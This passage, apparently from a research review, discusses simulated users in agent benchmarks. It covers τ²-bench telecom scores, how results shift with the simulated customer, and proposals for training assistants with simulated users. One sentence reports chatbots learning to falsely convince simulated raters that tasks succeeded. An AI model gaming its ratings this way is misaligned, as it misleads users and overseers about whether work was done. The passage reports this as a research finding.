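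Scores have risen steeply since then. At launch, GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9, both as reported by the developers. If the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is right, sharing control with the customer can lower its score on these tasks by at most 0.7 points, since no mode allows a score above 100 per cent. The large losses of 2025 therefore reflect the models of that year rather than a permanent effect of having two agents. A successor test is harder. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* lists a best score of 72.9 per cent, though from only four models.

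These scores also depend on the simulated customer. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom* lists results from January 2026 for the same assistants with two different simulated customers.

| Assistant | GPT-4.1 as customer | GPT-5.1 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.9% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.1 is ahead by almost 16 points with one simulated customer and behind by 11 with the other. Changing the simulated customer affected the first assistant's score more than adding a customer had affected either model's score in the original experiment. Steel.dev, which also tracks these scores, warns that developers use different prompts, tool descriptions and numbers of trials, so small gaps between scores mean little.

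The customer in τ²-bench follows a fixed policy, even though the benchmark is described as having two agents. The designers deliberately limited the customer to reacting to the assistant's requests, and they score only the assistant. The assistant therefore faces a POMDP in which the state of the phone and the customer's instructions are hidden. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, although some of their customers are described as more or less familiar with technology. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) adds differences in expertise and tests whether the assistant adapts to the kind of person it infers the customer to be.

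Developers also use simulated users for training. Barres and colleagues describe APIGen-MT, a 2025 system that plans sequences of connected tool calls, simulates conversations that follow these plans, and trains assistants on the conversations. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to service assistants and uses τ²-bench as a test. It measures separately whether the assistant gave the user all the necessary information and whether the database ended in the right state. An assistant trained with a single simulated customer could become as specialised as the self-play cooks, and the HyperCLOVA scores suggest how much a different customer might then affect its performance.

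Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed training language models through assistance games. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and a second would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and would gain less from falsely convincing the user that it had succeeded. Williams and colleagues saw chatbots learn this kind of deception when simulated users supplied the ratings. But Laidlaw and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and the simulated user could still be a fixed part of the environment.

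### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes only whether the simulated user can adapt while keeping the task, users, human data and solver the same. Carroll and colleagues came closest, but their self-play partner differed from the imitation model in two ways. It learned along with the agent, and it did not resemble people. The failure of self-play could be due to the second difference alone.

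The missing experiment could be run in Overcooked. Two agents would train with the same algorithm and with partners based on the same recordings. One agent's partner would keep its imitated policy, while the other's would start from that policy and adapt to the agent at a rate measured in people. Both agents would then play many games with new people. If adaptation matters, the agent trained with the adapting partner should do no better than the other at first, but should outperform it as people get used to it. Most of these studies gave participants only a single short session, which could miss this difference.
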